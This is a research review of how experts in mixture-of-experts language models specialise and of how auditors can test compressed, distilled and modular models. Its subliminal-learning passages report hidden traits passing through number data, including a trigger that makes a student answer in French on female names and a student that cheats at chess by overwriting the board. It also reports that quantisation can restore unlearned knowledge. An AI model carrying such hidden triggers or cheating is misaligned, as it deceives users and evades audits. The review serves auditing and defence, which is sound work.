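Researchers disagree about how the experts in a language model divide the work. The OLMoE and DeepSeek teams report that the experts in their mixtures specialise in whole subjects, such as biology or code. The Mixtral and OpenMoE teams concluded that routing depends mainly on the token itself or its role in the sentence. Wang and colleagues' ordinary mixture, which grouped tokens by word type, fits this view. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) argues that experts instead perform small operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics.

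Many experts may also have no speciality that people would recognise. A router typically scores each expert by multiplying the token's vector by a list of weights, which divides the space of possible vectors into regions. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) show in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that when only one expert runs per token, each region is a cone, so doubling a vector's length doesn't change which expert processes it. The routing rule doesn't require these regions to match human concepts.

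An experiment with images supports a mild version of this idea. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025) trained a mixture-of-experts model to reconstruct sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils. The reconstruction error was about 15.7 when the router was free to divide the sketches among seven experts, compared with 16.6 when each of five experts handled one category. The two extra experts may explain part of the improvement. The router's groups resembled the five categories but didn't match them exactly (a correlation of 0.80).

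Much of the evidence about language models comes from counting how often the router picks each expert on texts with known labels. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, object that this method can find only categories the researchers chose in advance, which are usually broad. The labels also apply to whole texts, while the router works token by token. In a maths problem about sharing apples, every word of the story counts as maths. Even an expert that the router picks often may contribute little to the layer's output.

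### Probing single neurons

Herbst and colleagues compared six mixtures with six dense models using k-sparse probing, a method from Gurnee and colleagues (2023). A probe is a simple classifier used to detect a concept from a model's activations, and *k* is the number of neurons it may use. They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of code and 10 simple properties of text, such as containing a digit.

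For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They calculated each neuron's average activation on the examples and on the other tokens, and kept the *k* neurons with the largest difference. They trained the probe on three quarters of the tokens and tested it on the rest. The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged tokens that are examples of the concept) and recall (the share of examples that the probe flags), and is 1 for a perfect probe. They repeated this with 1 to 64 neurons in every layer of the dense models and every expert of the mixtures, and reported the best layer or expert for each concept.

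If a probe works well with one neuron, that neuron responds mainly to the concept. If it needs 32 neurons, the model spreads the concept over many neurons. The mixtures scored higher than the dense models, especially at *k* = 1, where a single neuron often did nearly as well as a larger group.

Size alone doesn't explain the difference. OLMoE scored clearly higher than the dense model OLMo-7B, though both have about 7 billion weights in total and OLMoE uses only about 1 billion per token. Mixtures that activate a smaller share of their experts also tended to score higher. For example, Qwen3-30B, which uses eight of its 128 experts, did better than Mixtral, which uses two of its eight.

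However, the mixtures had many more chances to produce a high score:

| Model | Share of experts active per token | Layers or experts to choose from | Neurons in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | Not applicable | 32 | 11,008 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 14,336 |
| OLMoE | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 768 |

Suppose every probe would be right 80% of the time on unlimited data. In OLMo-7B, each test uses 1,250 tokens, and the best of 32 independent probes would score about 82% by luck. An OLMoE expert receives an eighth of the tokens on average, so its test uses about 156, and the best of 1,024 such probes would score about 90%. Real probes are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller. But the number of candidates also rises as routing becomes sparser, so selecting the best probe could explain part of that trend too.

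Having more neurons to choose from also makes it more likely that one of them really is clean. The results therefore suggest that mixtures contain at least one clean neuron for most of these concepts, but they don't show that a typical neuron in a mixture is cleaner than one in a dense model.

The scores also count only the tokens that the router sent to the expert. Suppose an expert receives 300 of the 2,500 digits in the sample, and one of its neurons detects all 300 with no false positives. The neuron's F1 score is 1, but it has found only 12% of all the digits, and its score over the whole sample would be 0.21. The filtering can also make the test too easy. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are digits, a probe that labels every token a digit scores 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample.

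Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router acts as a first filter. They chose this method to measure what an expert represents on its own tokens, which is reasonable because an expert never processes the others. But the router's filtering then helps identify the concept, while a probe of a dense model has no such help. They describe no control for this or for having more experts to choose from. A fairer comparison would divide the dense layers into a similar number of groups of neurons and test each group on a similarly filtered sample.

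### Superposition in small mixtures

Chaudhari and colleagues give a reason to expect cleaner representations in mixture-of-experts models. They used small networks like those in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct it. Any two features can interfere in a dense network, but features stored in different experts can't interfere when a mixture runs only one expert at a time.

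In one experiment, networks had to store 100 features in 20 numbers. The dense network stored more than 20 features by overlapping their directions, which is called superposition. Mixture-of-experts networks with the same 20 numbers divided among their experts stored closer to one feature per number, and superposition decreased as the number of experts rose from four to 20. The share of experts active at a time stayed at 20% to 25%, so this result concerns the number of experts rather than the share in use.

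The dense network reconstructed its inputs more accurately in every case, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixtures had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features. In principle, a mixture can avoid superposition without losing accuracy by having one expert for every combination of features. This takes 190 experts for 20 features with at most two present at a time, and about 17 trillion for 100 features with at most ten present.

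In these networks, Chaudhari and colleagues also measure a slightly different property from the one the probes measure. They call a feature monosemantic if its direction hardly overlaps with those of other features. Such a feature can still activate several neurons, so a probe that uses only one neuron could miss it. Even by this definition, 461 of 1,000 experts with an ordinary random initialisation represented no feature monosemantically.

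Chaudhari and colleagues say it is uncertain whether their findings apply to real language models. Their networks have no attention, their features are artificial and independent of each other, and often only one simple expert runs at a time. They also didn't test how reducing superposition affects performance on practical tasks.

### Describing a whole expert

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe entire experts in words. They measured how much an expert changes the residual stream by multiplying the size of its output by its gate value, the same quantity that REAP uses to decide which experts to delete. They searched 2 million tokens of text and took the 40 passages where this quantity peaked highest. A language model read 20 of them, along with the words the expert made more likely, and wrote a one-sentence label. It then had to use the label to distinguish ten of the remaining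 passages from ten that belonged to other experts.

Researchers labelled all the experts in 14 layers of three mixture-of-experts models, and most labels had an F1 score above 0.8. One OLMoE expert handles the endings of chemical names, and another closes brackets in LaTeX. An expert in Qwen3-30B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. But an OLMoE expert processes about 250,000 of the 2 million tokens, and its label is based on the 40 passages where it responds most strongly, so the label may not describe what the expert usually does. Labels can also be too narrow. One expert was labelled as completing abbreviations because 11 of the 20 passages contained "i.e.", but it also helps to complete words such as "jungle" and "Answers".

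To test the labels on new text, a language model wrote sentences in which each expert should make a particular word more likely. One expert, for example, should run at "the" in "the elephant in the room" and promote "room". Herbst and colleagues tried 20 sentences for each of 30 OLMoE experts. The router consistently selected the expected expert, and in most cases that expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the word. But only eight experts run per token, so any of them that makes the word more likely is automatically in the top eight. On sentences written for other experts, the expert stayed inactive 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% expected from random routing. The best-supported finding is therefore that the labels predicted when an expert would run. The researchers didn't switch the experts off to see whether the model's answers changed.

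They also argue that experts are narrow because the words each expert promotes differ more from the layer's average when the vocabulary is divided into 5,000 groups than when it is divided into ten. This is weak evidence, since using finer groups generally increases the measured difference for any expert.

#### An autoencoder for the experts

Zhuo and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, each with about a million features, on the outputs of three layers of Qwen3-30B, which avoided choosing categories in advance. A layer's output is the sum of its experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate, and an autoencoder calculates a feature's activation from that sum by multiplication and addition. The activation therefore splits exactly into one contribution per expert, plus a constant. If three experts contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a feature, their shares are 60%, 30% and 10%.

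An expert counts as dominant for a feature if its average share is at least 20%. Between 57% and 62% of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two. If all 128 experts contributed equally, each would have a share of only 0.8%. But a feature that appears in one narrow context may always involve the same eight experts, whose equal shares would be 12.5% each, so the 20% threshold is less strict for such features.

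They then had GPT-5.5 describe a sample of each expert's features. Some experts in layer 30 had a clear theme:

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share among the other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java programming | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Web pages | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These are selected examples, and others are less tidy. Expert 72 combines algorithms with exercise and health, so an expert can be polysemantic, like a neuron. When GPT-5.5 sorted all 128 experts into 11 groups, 36 fell into three groups that aren't subjects: the form of the text, language, and names and identifiers.

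The results suggest why earlier studies disagreed. The tokens on which expert 72 has the most weight are mainly words such as "the" and "of", so someone who counts tokens would think it handles grammar. But one of its features activates only on the "<=" sign in a binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. A feature reflects the surrounding text as well as the token on which the expert runs. On this evidence, many experts handle narrow subjects and others handle the form of the text, even without EMO's rule for grouping experts by topic.

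Zhuo and colleagues studied only one model, on text they chose themselves. They did not test whether removing an expert mainly affects the features it dominates, leaving that to future work. Their autoencoders are also imperfect, since one real feature may appear as several or be absorbed into another. Still, their study and the labels from Herbst and colleagues together provide good evidence that people can describe many experts, at least roughly. The evidence that individual neurons are cleaner is weaker, because the probes lack the necessary controls.

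### Modules inside ordinary networks

A network without experts may still contain modules. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan and colleagues (2021) measured how well a network divides into groups of neurons with strong connections within groups and weak ones between them. Nainani (2024) reports in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that trained networks were more clusterable than networks with random starting weights. This finding is about connections, so we can't tell from it whether each group has a role that a person could describe.

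Brain-inspired modular training, which Ziming Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, encourages such groups to form. It gives every neuron a position in space and penalises connections according to their strength and length, because brains also favour short connections. A connection four times as long as another of equal strength receives about four times the penalty. The software also periodically swaps the positions of neurons in a layer if this lowers the total penalty. Neurons that work together end up close to each other, so the groups are visible in a diagram of the network.

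Nainani tested whether this helps software that finds circuits automatically. The software used activation patching on small networks that recognise handwritten digits. To find a circuit for detecting circles, for example, it copied activations from an image of an 8 into a run on a 3, and kept the neurons that did most to restore the original output. The table compares the resulting circuits:

| Training method | Difference from the full network's output | Connections left out of the circuit | Time to find it |
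|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 86.4% | 95.4 seconds |
| Penalty on strength only | 2.34 | 95.5% | 94.3 seconds |
| Brain-inspired | 1.27 | 98.6% | 93.8 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from penalising strong connections, which makes the network sparser whether or not it forms modules. On a second task, detecting straight lines, the brain-inspired network's circuit was hardly more accurate than the simpler-penalty network's (1.33 compared with 1.38). Nainani concludes that modular training speeds up the search, but the saving was less than 3%, and swapping neurons increased the memory needed for training by about half. The circuit also may not detect circles, since a 3 and an 8 differ in other ways. Nainani warns that a very sparse network might force unrelated features into the same neurons, which would make its circuits harder to interpret.

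#### Navigation modules

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the method to agents trained with rewards to move around small grids. The agents' networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Separate groups of neurons formed for different directions of movement, such as left and right or up and down. An algorithm found these groups by searching for strong internal connections and neurons that tend to activate together.

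The researchers then checked each module's role by changing its weights. Setting all the weights in one module to −50 effectively disabled it, and the agent then moved up or down 95% less often. Disabling a module in another agent reduced forward and backward moves by 83%. In the games with moving obstacles, agents with a disabled module succeeded less often, but the share of their moves that ended in failure did not increase. The remaining modules apparently still produced sensible moves. In a less strongly penalised network, disabling the module for left and right moves reduced them by only 42%.

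This is stronger evidence about a module's role than a label, because the researchers changed the module and observed the expected effect. But the task made it easy for such modules to form, because the agents received each object's position as a separate coordinate for each direction. A network could therefore handle each direction almost independently, whereas few language tasks can be divided so neatly.

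When modules first appeared, the agents' success rate had fallen by about 11% to 13% in the two games with obstacles and by less than 1% in the other game. The final networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer weights, so the same training made them both smaller and easier to describe. In the video game Pong, the agent's network formed only one module, but the researchers could see from its few connections that it relied on the opponent's position. Such an agent can fail if the opponent plays differently, so they retrained it without that information. Others had already found this weakness in Pong agents, but the example shows how a simpler network can help someone find a fault. Neither Nainani nor Soligo and colleagues tested whether people understood the modular networks faster or more accurately.

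### From modules to the whole model's behaviour

There is very little evidence that anyone can predict a language model's behaviour from descriptions of its experts. Herbst and colleagues' labels predicted when an expert would run and which word it would promote, but not what the model would write. Qwen3-30B has 48 layers, each of which can combine its experts in about 1.4 trillion ways, and the labels don't cover the attention layers in between. An auditor would also need to know how the experts' contributions add up and how later layers use them.

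Assigning roles to experts in advance doesn't solve this problem. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied small classifiers that combine different kinds of input, such as a film's poster and plot summary. Training encouraged some experts to use only one kind of input, another to use what the inputs share, and another to use information that appears only when the inputs are combined. The researchers tested whether explanations of the classifiers' decisions were faithful, meaning they identified the parts of the input the classifiers used. They hid the parts an explanation ranked highest and measured how much more the prediction changed than when they hid random parts.

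On a set of user interface images, a plain mixture scored 16.5 on this test and one with assigned roles scored 13.2, though both classified the images about equally well. Assigning roles therefore didn't make the explanations more faithful. Kim and colleagues suspected that experts with different roles were still representing the same information, so they added a penalty for similar activations. With both the roles and the penalty, the score rose to 29.1, although it varied widely between the three training runs. With the penalty but no roles, the score was only 17.5.

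A test on artificial data supports their explanation. The researchers built each task to match the role of one of four experts, so they knew which expert the router should favour. The matching expert received an average of 24% of the routing weight without the penalty, about chance level, and 35% with it. Even with the penalty, nearly two thirds of the weight went to experts whose roles didn't fit the task.

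## Auditing compressed, distilled and modular models

Nobody can yet use descriptions of a language model's experts to predict what it will write, so auditors mostly have to test its behaviour. Their results apply only to the version they tested. In *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara (2026) argues that developers usually evaluate a model at full precision, then release a compressed version and rarely repeat the evaluation. He wants evaluators to report the precision of the version they tested and to include open-ended questions in several languages.

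The essay cites no survey of how often developers retest, and the gap doesn't exist for every model. OpenAI, for example, released gpt-oss with most of its weights already at 4 bits. The evidence that compression causes harm is also mixed. In Ferrara's experiments, compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B still refused 98% of harmful requests. They often wrote stereotypes in open-ended answers, but the independent judge rated only versions with about 5 bits per weight or fewer, so its ratings don't show that compression was the cause. A second set of about 960 prompts provides better evidence, because the share of biased answers rose as the weights went from about 5 bits to 3. It rose from 13.5% to 23.0% according to the independent judge, and from 3.5% to 21.9% according to a judge from the Qwen family.

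Recording the precision is sensible, but Ferrara's essay gets one figure wrong. Ferrara writes that labels such as "2-bit" understate compression by a factor of three to 14, but by Ferrara's own measurements they overstate it by 11% to 40%. Three to 14 is roughly how many times smaller the models are than at 16 bits. The label and the file also don't show the precision at which the model calculates, because the software that runs it can multiply at 16 bits or at 4. An audit should therefore record the software as well.

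### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a version that the provider itself distils or quantises as the same model as the original, so this duty extends to those versions. The guidelines' passage on a model's lifecycle calls for continuous assessment, with fuller checks at regular intervals and before key decisions, but it doesn't require separate tests for each version.

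The rules are much looser for anyone else who compresses a model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Quantising a model can take minutes, so a company that publishes a 4-bit version of someone else's model would normally have used far less compute than that.

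Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It normally requires independent external evaluators to test the most advanced models, but makes an exception for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the provider has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier one on quick benchmarks. The provider must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference between the models that would materially increase the risk.

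A compressed copy will usually meet the benchmark condition, because compression rarely raises scores. But it may also refuse fewer harmful requests, as Minitron-Width did, which tests of ability don't measure. The last condition covers weakened safeguards, but a provider that never tested the copy's refusals may not know they have weakened. It is also unclear whether the exception applies to a provider's own compressed versions, since the Commission treats them as the same model as the original. Any full evaluation must match the model's expected use. The code's examples are the surrounding software and tools, but the same principle would be a reason to test at the precision users will get.

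### Testing whether a copy is equivalent

Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, and an auditor wants to be able to detect a rate of 2% in the compressed copy. The usual formula for the number of prompts per model is

prompts = 7.85 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*q* − *p*)²

where *p* and *q* are the two rates. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when the rates are equal. For 1% and 2%, the auditor needs about 2,300 prompts per model. Distinguishing 10% from 20% takes only about 200, so rare behaviour is much more expensive to test.

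A smaller test can easily miss the difference. With 200 prompts, the original might give two harmful answers and the copy four, a difference that isn't statistically significant. This doesn't show that the models are equivalent, because the copy's true rate could still be more than three percentage points higher. To claim equivalence, the auditor should first choose the largest acceptable increase, then show that the data rule out anything larger. If both models have a true rate of 1%, ruling out an increase of one point takes about 1,200 prompts per model.

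Running both models on the same prompts makes the test more efficient. The auditor then compares the number of prompts on which only the copy gave a harmful answer with the number on which only the original did. The saving depends on how many of the original's harmful answers the copy repeats. For rates of 1% and 2%, the auditor needs:

| Share of the original's harmful answers that recur in the copy | Prompts needed |
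|---|---|
| No more than chance | 2,300 |
| Half | 1,600 |
| 80% | 1,100 |
| All | 780 |

In the last case, 780 prompts would produce about eight changed answers, all for the worse. The auditor can read them and look for a common language or topic. Some answers will change at random, so it helps to run a nearly lossless 8-bit version on the same prompts for comparison, as Kaya did. Ferrara estimates that measuring the effect of compression on stereotypes within one model family would take several hundred to over 1,000 paired prompts. In his comparison of five families, the independent judge rated only 60 answers for each version.

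These calculations assume that the judge makes no errors. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the measured rates become about 2% and 3%, and an unpaired test needs about 3,900 prompts per model instead of 2,300. A person should therefore check at least the answers that changed.

### Hidden traits in distilled students

An equivalence test compares a model with an original that the auditor already knows well. With a distilled student, the auditor also has to check whether the teacher passed on a trait that nobody thought to test for. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a teacher can pass on a trait through training data that has no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning.

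Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, such as pandas, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a student from the same base model on 10,000 of the remaining lists. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher without that instruction. Then they asked both students to name their favourite animal.

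The effect varied widely. In a test with politicians instead of animals, the control version of Qwen2.5-7B named Trump in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78%. But Qwen named elephants, dogs and tigers less often after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals, and Ministral showed almost no effect.

#### Why the starting point matters

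Cloud, Le and colleagues attributed the effect to the starting weights that teacher and student share. Suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, which both start at zero. Its preference for owls equals *a*, while the numbers it writes depend on *a* + *b*. If the teacher acquires the preference by raising *a* to 1, its numbers change too. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to match those numbers will raise both weights to 0.5. It now has half the teacher's preference, although it trained only on numbers. More generally, under certain conditions, a student that shares the teacher's starting weights and imitates its outputs will move its weights in a similar direction to the teacher's. In a model with different starting weights, the numbers and the preference may depend on different weights, and the original study found no transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

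Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, later found weaker transfer without a shared starting point. They trained many students on number lists and counted those that named the teacher's favourite animal with a higher probability than any control student:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
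| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Tang and colleagues found that, in on-policy distillation, sharing a base model did not consistently help a preference pass from teacher to student. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Much of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, which remained available even though they had removed those names from the training text. Transfer fell sharply when they excluded the names from the loss in a related experiment.

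#### Limits of the effect

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect appeared when they trained small adapters but disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues have since produced it with full training in a small model, so adapters aren't essential. Nief and colleagues also showed that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, a Qwen model named wolves in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one. Its original rate was 9%. An auditor who tests without the system prompt that users' software adds could therefore miss an acquired trait.

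The student may also acquire a trait that differs from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in tests with 30 colours, a teacher's preference for one colour sometimes increased the student's preference for a related colour more than for the same colour. A test for only the teacher's exact preference would miss this.

Most of these experiments concern harmless preferences, but more serious behaviour can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student from the same base model, trained only on the teacher's numbers, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at chess, for example by overwriting the position on the board. A student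 trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The chess student and the main French-speaking student learned from the teacher's probabilities as well as its chosen tokens.

#### Filtering and tracing

Filtering the training text for mentions of a trait can't reliably prevent this kind of transfer. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher with a trait from ordinary ones, but it scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. Using a teacher with a different base model lowers the risk when the student trains on text, but Tang and colleagues' results show that some risk remains.

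An auditor may be able to find a trait in the student's weights instead. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that calculates directions for particular words from the base model, then compares them with the changes an adapter makes to the model. The auditor doesn't need the training data, but does need both the adapter and the base model.

Subliminal transfer is a poor test of where a model came from. Strong transfer through numbers suggests that two models share a base, but models without a common base can also show some transfer. Ministral showed almost none even with itself as the teacher. Auditors therefore need records of the student's base model, its teacher and the teacher's own training data. The training data matter because equally biased teachers can pass on different amounts of a preference. Tang and colleagues found much less transfer when statements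 of the preference came at the start of the teacher's training documents instead of the end.

### Removed knowledge that returns

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a finished model through further training, called unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports that quantising these models to 4 bits tends to restore the removed knowledge, while at 8 bits they behave much as they do at full precision.

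Rounding can have this effect because it erases small changes to the weights. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.30 to 0.28. On the 4-bit grid from the earlier example, with steps of 0.129, both values round to 0.257, so the quantised weight is the same with or without unlearning. An 8-bit grid over the same range has steps of about 0.007, so it stores the two values as roughly 0.298 and 0.283. Larger changes would survive 4-bit rounding but would probably do more harm to the model's other abilities.

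Distillation can make it harder to restore an ability that has been removed from a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), researchers suppressed an ability with one of three unlearning methods, then trained a student with random starting weights to imitate the result. Some experiments used models trained on Korean and English. The student imitates a teacher that no longer shows the ability, but doesn't copy the weights in which traces of it may remain, so retraining the student to recover the ability is harder. This protection takes a lot of compute, because the student took as many training steps as the original model. It also depends on the random starting weights. A student that begins with the teacher's weights, as in Minitron or quantisation-aware distillation, could keep the suppressed knowledge.

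Someone can deliberately prepare a model to behave differently once another person quantises it. Auditors should therefore test for removed knowledge in the version users receive, and retrain that version to see how quickly the knowledge returns.

### Removable modules and the number of versions

With a modular model, an auditor can delete a module and run both versions on the same prompts. If the model's virology answers get much worse, and deleting other modules of the same size doesn't have this effect, the deleted module probably contributed to those answers. But the remaining model may still hold part of the knowledge, and a user may be able to restore the rest, as in the gradient routing experiments. The module may also have mattered even if the score doesn't change, because other parts may have compensated for its loss.

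Modules also multiply the versions that need testing. A model with four modules that developers can switch on or off has 16 combinations, and one with ten has 1,024. Testing each module alone isn't enough, because modules can interact, as Roland and colleagues' adapters did. Testing all 16 combinations with 2,300 prompts each takes 36,800 answers. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 56%. Keeping that overall chance at 5% requires about 4,300 prompts per combination.

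The problem is much worse if users can choose which experts to keep. There are about 10³⁰ ways to select 32 of the 127 routed experts in a single layer of EMO. An auditor can test the selections a developer publishes, but not every selection a user might make with their own sample questions.

Smaller and more modular models give auditors some advantages. An auditor can run more test prompts on a cheaper model for the same money, and with open weights can also examine activations, delete parts and try retraining. Even when a model is closed, a readable imitation like those in Distill-and-Compare can suggest what to investigate. But a cheaper model helps only if it is the version that people use. Results from a 4-bit copy may not hold for a service that runs at 16 bits, just as a developer's tests at 16 bits may not hold for a 4-bit release.

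Repeating a full evaluation for every version would take too long. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most of the serious risks their code covers. A more practical approach is to evaluate one version fully, run paired tests on every other version before release, and repeat the full evaluation if a paired test shows a material difference. For modular models, this is feasible only if the developer limits users to a short list of tested module combinations.
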